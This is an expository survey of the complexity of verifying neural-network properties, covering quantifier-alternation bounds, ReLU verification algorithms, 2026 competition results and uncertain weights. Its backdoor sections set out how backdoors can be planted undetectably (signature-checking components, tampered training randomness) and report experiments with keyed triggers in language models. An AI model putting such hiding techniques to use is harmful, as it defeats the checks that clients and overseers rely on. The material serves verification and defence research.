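Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that the difficulty of deciding sentences about the reals with addition and order is determined by how many times the quantifiers alternate between "exists" and "for all". A block is a run of neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind, and deciding sentences with k alternating blocks is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is NP-complete for a single "exists" block and co-NP-complete for a single "for all" block. With two blocks, it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ if "exists" comes first and for Π₂ᴾ if "for all" comes first.

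This is much less than the exponential memory used in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* (Ferrante and Rackoff, 1975) for sentences with any number of quantifier alternations. The properties above have at most two blocks of quantifiers.

Sontag's theorem gives an upper bound for every property with a given prefix, but a particular property may be easier to check. For instance, if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, the network computes a linear function, and linear programming can check its "for all" properties in polynomial time. Proving that a property is hard requires translating a known hard problem into it. Wurm's classification for ReLU networks, which includes some earlier results, gives such a proof for some properties but not others.

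| Property | Prefix | Proved complete for | Only an upper bound | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some permitted input gives an output in a given region | ∃ | NP | | |
| Every permitted input gives a permitted output | ∀ | co-NP | | |
| Two networks agree on every input | ∀ | co-NP | | |
| Monotonicity, counterfactual fairness, non-interference | ∀ | co-NP | | |
| All inputs with outputs in a given region are close together | ∀ | co-NP | | |
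| A trigger exists, with values from a finite alphabet | ∃∀ | Σ₂ᴾ | | |
| A trigger exists, with any real values | ∃∀ | | Σ₂ᴾ | None |
| Every input has a small change that alters its class | ∀∃ | | Π₂ᴾ | None |
| Outputs for two populations are close | ∀∃ | | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

The fifth row concerns privacy. If all inputs that give similar outputs are close together, anyone who sees an output learns roughly what the input was, so a designer who wants privacy hopes the sentence is false.

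The same tool can often check different properties that have the same complexity. For example, non-interference holds exactly when two copies of a network, given the same public inputs but separate secret inputs, always produce the same output. A program that checks whether two networks are equivalent can therefore decide non-interference.

The quantifier prefix determines the level only if the quantified variables are all inputs. A sentence that also quantifies over weights contains products of two variables, so it is no longer in linear arithmetic.

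### Finding a trigger with a robustness verifier

A backdoor scanner could try each possible trigger and use a robustness verifier to check whether all inputs with that trigger are assigned to the target class. Even a patch of ten greyscale pixels, each with 256 possible values, allows 256¹⁰ triggers, roughly 10²⁴. A scanner that uses each answer to choose its next query might need far fewer queries, but Wurm's result implies that no scanner can always be right with polynomially many queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

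The reason is that each query is a co-NP problem, and an answer to an NP question also settles the opposite co-NP question. If polynomially many queries were always enough, a polynomial-time program with instant answers to NP questions could therefore detect triggers. The problems that such a program can solve form the class Δ₂ᴾ. Since trigger detection is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, all of Σ₂ᴾ and every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy would then lie in Δ₂ᴾ. Most complexity theorists expect that the hierarchy does not collapse this way, but nobody has proved it.

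This is a worst-case statement. Existing scanners, such as Neural Cleanse, use heuristics to search for triggers and may work well on many networks.

The hardness proof starts from logical formulas with two groups of true-false variables, u and v. Deciding whether some choice of u makes such a formula true for every choice of v is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Wurm builds a network in which the trigger's pixels represent u and the other inputs represent v, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A trigger for the target class then exists exactly when such a u exists.

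The argument fails if a trigger pixel can take any real value. At ½, the network evaluates both "u" and "not u" as false, so a trigger can exist even when no suitable u does. Many scanners treat pixel values as continuous, and Wurm suggests this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but the evidence is one small formula. The explanation also seems more plausible for triggers with only a few possible values than for photographs, whose pixels have 256 levels, including some very close to ½.

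### Backdoors that no efficient program can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input's classification by altering the input slightly. For example, it could tell loan applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that a bank's classifier approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones.

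One way to backdoor any classifier is to add a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, though someone who inspects the network may notice the extra component.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a program that can read all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays hidden in certain networks with one hidden layer, including a type of ReLU network, under standard assumptions that particular computational problems are hard. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

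The second construction also limits efficient verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust. If a sound polynomial-time verifier certified honestly trained networks noticeably more often, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which is impossible under the assumptions. So such a verifier can hardly ever certify honestly trained networks, even if they are robust.

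A property that is undetectable in this sense can still be decidable. Whether a given ReLU network's classification changes somewhere near a given input can be written as a sentence of linear real arithmetic, which a complete verifier would settle with enough time. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues is also independent of Wurm's completeness theorem. Wurm's theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns the hardest networks, so most could still be easy to check. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on cryptographic assumptions and rule out efficient detection for networks that an attacker builds.

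Not every attacker can achieve this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure then has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn this too. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key was random enough to make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to learn. The argument doesn't help a defender who has never seen a trigger or cover companies that choose the weights or random numbers themselves.

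### Properties that resist formalisation

Some requirements are hard to write as a first-order sentence. Stating that an image classifier recognises dogs as dogs, for example, requires a formula that is true of exactly those lists of pixel values that show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that formula would probably not need a neural network. Engineers instead verify local robustness around pictures that people have labelled. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition, so specifications approximate them by small regions around the training examples. A new photograph of a dog may lie far outside all of these regions, and then the proof does not apply to it. If someone mislabelled a training picture, the proof may establish that the network is consistently wrong around it.

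Translating a meaningful input into numbers can also change the property. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. The exact condition is x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but each "or" can greatly increase the computation needed for verification, so users commonly write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof for this larger range still covers both possible inputs, but a counterexample at x = 0.97 doesn't correspond to either answer.

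A first-order sentence for "causes no harm" needs a model of the world as well as a definition of harm. The ACAS Xu property about an approaching aircraft restricts the advice the network gives. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on how the pilot responds and how both aircraft move, so a sentence about collisions needs variables and formulas for these too. A proof of that sentence applies to real flights only to the extent that the formulas describe pilots and aircraft accurately.

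Fairness properties may be easy to write but miss what people care about. The sentence for counterfactual fairness compares inputs that differ only in a protected attribute. A network that ignores the attribute but discriminates by postcode satisfies it, even if the postcode nearly determines the attribute. The sentence about two populations compares which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. If both groups can receive any score from 0 to 1, the sentence is true even when one group nearly always scores low. Requiring equal approval rates would mean counting inputs or measuring their probability, which "for all" and "there exists" over individual inputs do not do. Wurm leaves the complexity of such counting problems open.

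Exact non-interference is easy to write, but almost any trained model violates it. If the secret input correlates with anything useful in the training data, the network will probably give it some weight, and a difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to make the sentence false. Wurm's alternative is to compare the outputs for two populations, which adds an alternation. Another option is to allow a tolerance:

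∀x ∀x′ (the public inputs are equal → ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ δ).

This sentence still has only "for all" quantifiers, so checking it remains in co-NP if the distance is the largest change in any single output. In the example network, let x₂ be the secret input. Changing x₂ can change y by at most ½, which happens when x₁ = ½. The sentence is therefore true for δ = ½ and false for any smaller δ.

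## Deciding a property of a ReLU network

The example network from the previous section has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

A machine can determine whether y ever exceeds 3/2 by solving four small optimisation problems, one for each combination of on and off units. The same method works for every ReLU network, but each added unit can double the number of combinations. Much of the research on verification tools is about skipping most of these combinations.

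### Four linear programs

Suppose the property is that y ≤ 3/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier negates it and looks for inputs in that range that give y > 3/2. A hidden unit is on if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. An activation pattern specifies which units are on. Once the verifier fixes a pattern, y is a linear function of the inputs, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce the pattern. Finding the largest y for that pattern is therefore a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

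| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | y | Largest y | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | (1, ½) |
| On | Off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Off | On | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Every permitted input has one of these four patterns, so y is never more than 1 and the property holds.

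The stronger property y ≤ 3/4 fails on the input (1, 0), where the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and y = 1. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once, without trusting the tool that found it. A verdict that a property holds is harder to check, since the user has to trust that the tool covered every pattern. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal of the verification competition is for tools to back such verdicts with a checkable proof.

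A faster method computes a range for each unit separately. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Adding the ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. These interval bounds take only one pass through the network, but 2 is more than 3/2, so the tool returns "unknown" even though the property holds. The upper bound is loose because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x₂, and y could reach 2 only if x₂ were 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Interval bounds and the four linear programs are both sound, but only the linear programs are complete.

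### Why linear real arithmetic is decidable

Linear programs settle sentences with one block of quantifiers. Fourier–Motzkin elimination works for any pattern of quantifiers. To remove "there exists x" from a list of linear inequalities joined by "and", it rewrites each inequality that contains x as a lower or an upper bound on x. A suitable x exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound, because the real numbers have no gaps. Consider the pattern in which only the first unit is on, so that y = x₁ − x₂. Two eliminations show that this pattern contains no input with y > 3/2:

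∃x₂ (0 ≤ x₂ ∧ x₂ < x₁ − 3/2) is equivalent to 3/2 < x₁.

∃x₁ (3/2 < x₁ ∧ x₁ ≤ 1) is equivalent to 3/2 < 1, which is false.

The pattern also imposes other inequalities, but these could only rule out more inputs, so the example can leave them out.

If the formula contains "or", the procedure rewrites it as a list of alternatives, each made of inequalities joined by "and", and then eliminates x from each alternative separately. It replaces "not s < t" with t ≤ s. The rest works as in Presburger's procedure for the whole numbers, except that it needs no divisibility predicates. Fourier–Motzkin elimination can therefore decide any sentence of linear real arithmetic, including one that begins "there exists a trigger such that for all inputs".

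The method is slow because it pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. With 50 of each, eliminating one variable leaves 2,500 inequalities. If half of those are lower bounds on the next variable and half are upper bounds, the second elimination leaves about 1.6 million, and a third with the same even split would leave about 600 billion.

Bollig instead proves decidability with automata, which are machines that have a fixed number of states and no other memory. He writes each real number in binary as an endless string and places several numbers on parallel tracks. An automaton can check that x + y = z by reading three tracks together, since it only needs to store the carry between neighbouring columns. For "or" he combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either accepts. For "not" he builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the original rejects, and for "there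 exists x" he erases the track of x. After he erases all the tracks, the sentence is true exactly when the remaining automaton accepts something, and a program can check this. Some numbers have two binary forms (6.5 is both 110.1000… and 110.0111…), so the automata have to treat the two as equal.

The automata proof also shows that the theory of the reals with addition, order and a predicate for the integers is decidable, because an automaton can recognise the integers by checking the digits after the point. No automaton of this kind can check products of two variables. If one could, the same proof would show that the theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, which is false.

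### Simplex and search

Most properties that engineers verify have a single block of quantifiers, so practical tools seldom need quantifier elimination. To test whether linear inequalities have a solution, they often use the simplex method. The inputs that satisfy the inequalities form a region with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the objective improves. For the pattern with only the first unit on, the region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, ½). Starting at (0, 0), where y = 0, the method moves to (1, 0), where y = 1, and stops because no neighbouring corner is better. The method is usually fast, although some artificial linear programs make it visit exponentially many corners.

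The tool also has to search through the activation patterns. In an SMT solver, one part chooses truth values for the inequalities in the formula that satisfy its "and"s and "or"s. The simplex method then tests whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the simplex method returns a small set of inequalities that contradict each other, and the solver never again chooses that whole set. This can exclude many patterns at once. For example, given that the first unit's output is at most 1, the solver can rule out y > 3/2 with the second unit off, without separately examining the patterns where the first unit is on and off. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, works this way, though it uses bounds on the network's values as well as linear programs.

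### Why the problem is NP-complete

The reachability problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others. It is in NP because an activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit, can serve as a certificate. Linear programming can check in polynomial time whether some allowed input with that pattern produces the required output.

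Wurm credits the complexity result for ReLU networks to Guy Katz and colleagues and to Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange. Bollig gives Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof, which translates logical formulas into networks. A 3-CNF formula consists of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". His example is

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

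Deciding whether some choice of true and false makes such a formula true is NP-complete. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the first clause it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. Where a variable is negated, 1 − x replaces x. The network's output y is the sum over all clauses, so it counts how many are true. With X₁ and X₃ true and the others false, the second clause fails and y = 2. Making X₂ true as well gives y = 3, so the formula is satisfiable.

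This is not yet a correct translation, because the inputs can be fractions. If every input is ½, each clause computes 1 − max(0, −½) = 1, so every clause counts as true even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The network therefore has an additional output for each input x:

b = max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) − ½.

Each b equals 0 when its x is 0 or 1 and is non-zero otherwise. A formula with k clauses is then satisfiable exactly when some input gives y = k and makes every b equal to 0. The network needs only k + 2n hidden units in a single layer for n variables. Reachability is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

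The 2026 competition used such networks as a test because the organisers could know the right answers in advance. Edoardo Manino generated 100 formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per formula. NP-completeness therefore doesn't make every instance hard at practical sizes.

### Random noise on the weights

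The hardness proof uses carefully chosen weights. A trained network's weights are less regular, so one might hope that hard networks are rare and that a small random change to the weights would make them easy to verify. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that this happens with the simplex method. Random noise in the numbers of any linear program makes the method's expected running time polynomial, which helps explain why it works so well in practice.

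Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that noise doesn't have this effect on ReLU networks. In his model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight and constant independently. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time after the noise for every network the adversary might choose, randomised programs could solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible.

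The standard translation from formulas is too sensitive to noise in the weights to prove this. An unsatisfiable formula with m clauses may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of them. That one false clause changes the output by a fixed amount, while the combined effect of noise on all the weights grows with m. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false.

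For a formula with m clauses, Soltanalian's network uses four units per clause, and its largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest possible number of false clauses. The largest output is therefore m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 if every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. A threshold of 19m/60 is m/60 away from each of these values. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is very unlikely to exceed m/60. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore be used to determine whether such a formula is satisfiable, by translating the formula into a network and adding the noise.

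The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designs before noise is added, so it doesn't predict how long verification takes for a typical trained network. Soltanalian also notes that the theorem doesn't rule out fast algorithms for special cases, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs or with few units that can switch between on and off.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Early SMT solvers could only handle very small networks. They represented each ReLU unit with an "or", and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these "or"s quickly made the search space grow exponentially. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a better solver that treats h = max(0, z) as a basic condition alongside the linear ones.

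Reluplex first uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear conditions, temporarily allowing a unit's recorded output h to differ from max(0, z), where z is the unit's input. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. In the search for y > 3/2 in the example network, it might start with x = (1, 0) and record an output of 1 for both units. The second unit actually receives 0, so the solver has to change either the recorded output or the inputs, and this may break another condition, which then needs repair. If repairs to a unit keep failing, the solver splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the procedure stops, but in many cases none are. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), delaying splits often lets the solver disregard many of the ReLU conditions, which cause most of the difficulty.

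Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has six layers and 300 ReLU units, about ten times as many units as earlier methods could handle. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished.

The 2026 competition included 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than six seconds on each of the first 55. Faster hardware only partly explains these results, since the tool nnenum solved 183 without a graphics processor.

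### Branch and bound

The best current tools combine better bounds with a search that splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. They start by computing a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the number z that each unit receives. If L ≥ 0, the unit is always on and its output h equals z. If U ≤ 0, the unit is always off and h = 0. Only units with L < 0 < U are unstable, which means they may be on for some permitted inputs and off for others.

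For an unstable unit, the tool encloses the bent graph of max(0, z) between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

The lower line can be h ≥ az for any a between 0 and 1. In the example network, both units receive numbers between −1 and 1, so h ≤ (z + 1)/2 for each. Adding the two upper bounds gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + ½ ≤ 3/2.

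This proves the property y ≤ 3/2 without splitting. The interval bounds failed to prove it, but the linear bounds succeed because they keep x₂ as a variable, which cancels out.

To prove y ≤ 5/4, the tool has to branch, and it might split the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals the second unit's output, which is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1, and this case is settled. If it is on, the bound becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which still reaches 3/2 at (1, 0). The tool then splits the second unit, and y is at most 1 in both resulting cases. The search ends with three cases instead of four. In a network with thousands of units, a single bound may settle a huge number of patterns at once.

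Tools can also split the inputs, because narrower input ranges give tighter lines. Splitting the range of x₁ at ½ and ¾ gives upper bounds on y of 2/3, 0.9 and 1.2 in the three parts. All three are below 5/4, so this also proves the property. PyRAT splits the inputs for small networks and the units for larger ReLU networks.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, improves its bounds by using gradient ascent to adjust the lines, much as training adjusts weights. When it splits a unit, it uses the resulting condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in calculating the bounds. It runs on a graphics processor.

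For smaller networks it can instead use mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Soltanalian used such an encoding to check his results. The encoding gives each unstable unit a variable a that is 0 or 1, and four conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ua and h ≤ z − L(1 − a). These force the unit to be off if a = 0 and on if a = 1. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, with the same upper line as before.

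Tools usually search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once or twice, without ever branching, and returns "unknown" if they are too loose to prove the property. It solved 46% of the instances in the competition's main track, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN.

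### The 2026 competition results

The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, with networks from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on eight of the benchmarks.

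| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP: classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100: small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet: small photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
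| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Certified training: small photographs | Not stated | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |
| VGG-16: photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. It solved only 62% of the instances for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that straight lines approximate less well. All 36 of its traffic-sign results were counterexamples, and no tool proved any traffic-sign property.

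Training a network to be robust can make it easier to verify, but the verifier can still run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for the worst network. The competition benchmark deliberately includes many of the slow cases. Such training also lowers accuracy. One network, trained for changes to each pixel of up to 2/255 of the full range, classified 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

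Several tools also gave wrong verdicts, or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count both together:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported verdicts |
|---|---|
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, CORA | 1 each |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| Agate | 955 |

Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP. A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it, and rounding can introduce further errors. Anyone relying on a verdict of "holds" would benefit from running a second, independently written tool.

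The true number of errors could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can detect a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while the next-best tool proved 123. No tool refuted any of them, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT was also penalised on two other benchmarks, so its 200 verdicts are weak evidence that the properties hold. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to evade the usual attacks, and α,β-CROWN's only error occurred there.

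Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Their developers generally don't publish parameter counts, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with downloadable weights in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many. The competition's vision transformers may be a fairer comparison, since language models are transformers too. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as those, and α,β-CROWN could not settle more than a third of their instances.

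The properties in the safeNLP benchmark concern sentences, such as questions to a chatbot about whether it is human, but the tools verify only the last step in processing them. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The tools verify this network on boxes that contain the lists for a sentence and some of its rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may produce a list outside the box.

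## Smooth activations and uncertain weights

The formula for a ReLU network is linear only if the weights are fixed. If they can vary, for example because of memory faults, the formula contains products of two unknowns. A machine can still decide every sentence with products, but doing so takes more computation. Activation functions such as the sigmoid add the exponential function to the formula, and nobody knows whether a decision procedure exists for sentences that contain it.

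### Eliminating a variable from a polynomial

Tarski's procedure for the real numbers with addition and multiplication is impractical, because no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. In 1975 George Collins published a much faster method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides the space of the variables into finitely many cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one sample point in each cell is enough.

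Suppose the question is for which b and c the equation x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution. The method removes the variables one at a time and then adds them back:

1. Eliminate x. As b and c vary, the number of real roots can change only where two roots meet, which happens when b² − 4c = 0.
2. Eliminate c. For every b, the equation b² − 4c = 0 has exactly one solution, c = b²/4. Nothing changes as b varies, so one sample, b = 0, represents every b.
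3. Add c back. It can be below, at or above b²/4. For b = 0, the samples −1, 0 and 1 cover these cases.
4. Add x back. The polynomial x² − 1 has two roots, which divide the line into five cells (two points and three intervals). The polynomial x² has one root and gives three cells, while x² + 1 has none and gives one.

There are nine cells. The equation has a solution exactly when c is at or below b²/4, so ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. The same cells can be used to decide sentences with alternating quantifiers. For example, ∀b ∃c ∀x (x² + bx + c > 0) is true because, for every b, any c above b²/4 makes the polynomial positive for all x.

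The method takes a lot of computation because eliminating a variable requires roughly one new polynomial for each pair of old ones, to mark where their roots meet. If each step squares the number of polynomials, 10 become 10¹⁶ after four steps. The number of cells can therefore grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of quantifier elimination avoids this growth in the worst case. Since the formula for a network has a variable for each unit, the method is impractical even for a network with a few dozen units.

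### The existential theory of the reals

When products are allowed, answering a query with a single block of "there exists" quantifiers means deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is the existential theory of the reals, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that a program can translate into it in polynomial time. The class ∀ℝ contains the complements of these problems, such as deciding whether a system has no real solution.

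∃ℝ contains NP because polynomial equations can express true-false choices. For example, x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ lies within PSPACE, so polynomial memory is enough to solve any problem in ∃ℝ. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ differs from either class.

A solution to a polynomial system may be too long to write down, so it cannot always serve as a certificate. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on up to x₄₀ take only a few lines, but x₄₀ has more than 500 billion binary digits. Other systems have only irrational solutions. By contrast, if a linear system with rational coefficients has any solution, it has a rational one of moderate length, which is why an activation pattern and a linear program suffice for ReLU networks.

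A network whose units output z² can express any polynomial system, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Wurm notes that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for every non-linear polynomial activation and for the usual sigmoidal ones. Monotonicity is therefore ∀ℝ-hard for the same networks. This may explain why existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise linear models or are incomplete.

### When the weights can vary

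A cosmic ray or an attacker can change a network's weights by flipping a bit in memory, and analog chips store each weight only approximately. A verifier may therefore need to check whether any combination of weights within the tolerances can produce an unsafe output on a permitted input.

Wurm proved this problem ∃ℝ-complete even for networks of identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. Linear programming verifies such networks in polynomial time when the weights are fixed, but when the weights are variable, each layer after the first multiplies the previous layer's unknown outputs by unknown weights.

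The proof starts from a version of the existential theory of the reals in which every variable lies between ½ and 2 and every equation has the form ξₐ + ξ_b = ξ_c or ξₐξ_b = 1. These equations can express any polynomial system. Sums and reciprocals can produce squares, since 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), and squares can produce products. Rescaling keeps the numbers in range.

Wurm's network has one input, fixed at 1, and represents the system as follows:

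- For each variable ξᵢ, a variable weight pᵢ connects the input to a unit vᵢ. The unit's output equals the weight.
- For each equation ξₐ + ξ_b = ξ_c, the definition of "unsafe" includes vₐ + v_b = v_c.
- For each equation ξₐξ_b = 1, the network uses another variable weight q in two places. One connects the input to a unit o, so o = q. The other connects vₐ to a unit m, so m = qvₐ. The definition of "unsafe" includes o = v_b and m = 1, which together mean that vₐv_b = 1.

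Some combination of weights then produces an unsafe output exactly when the system has a solution. For example, the system ξ₁ + ξ₁ = ξ₂ and ξ₁ξ₂ = 1 has only one solution in the permitted range, ξ₁ = 1/√2 and ξ₂ = √2, so the only unsafe weights are p₁ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 and p₂ = q = √2 ≈ 1.4142. These weights are irrational, so a search through rational weights would never find them.

Tighter tolerances do not remove the difficulty. In the example, restricting p₁ to between 0.70 and 0.71, and p₂ and q to between 1.41 and 1.42, leaves the same irrational solution. In general, the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if no weight can vary by more than 1/Pᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. For c = 2 and 1,000 weights, that limit is one millionth. The theorem does not cover tolerances that shrink exponentially with the size of the network.

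An existing ReLU verifier cannot be extended to uncertain weights by treating them as extra variables in its mixed-integer program. The program allows only linear conditions, but each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, which are also variables. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no other translation into a mixed-integer program of polynomial size can work either. Methods such as interval bounds on the weights remain sound, but they may return "unknown".

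Wurm's construction uses the weight q on two connections, as convolutional layers share weights between connections. The complexity is unknown when each variable weight belongs to a single connection and has its own independent range, or when only one weight can vary. Wurm proves that the opposite question, whether every permitted combination of weights is safe, is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks, but does not prove this for identity networks. The ∃ℝ-hardness proof defines unsafe outputs by exact equations, so it does not establish how hard the problem is when outputs that nearly satisfy those equations also count as unsafe.

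Some products do not raise the complexity this much. One of the privacy properties above requires all inputs with outputs in a given region to be close together. Using Euclidean distance introduces squares, but the problem is still co-NP-complete. For each activation pattern, the largest distance occurs at a corner of a region with flat sides, and the coordinates of that corner are a short certificate. The squares occur only in one final condition, whereas a chain of d variable weights produces a product of d unknowns.

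### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

The sigmoid function σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The tanh function is a rescaled version with values between −1 and 1. Softmax takes a list of numbers z₁, …, zₖ and returns k positive numbers that add up to 1. The i-th is e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ)). Classifiers commonly use softmax to turn scores into probabilities.

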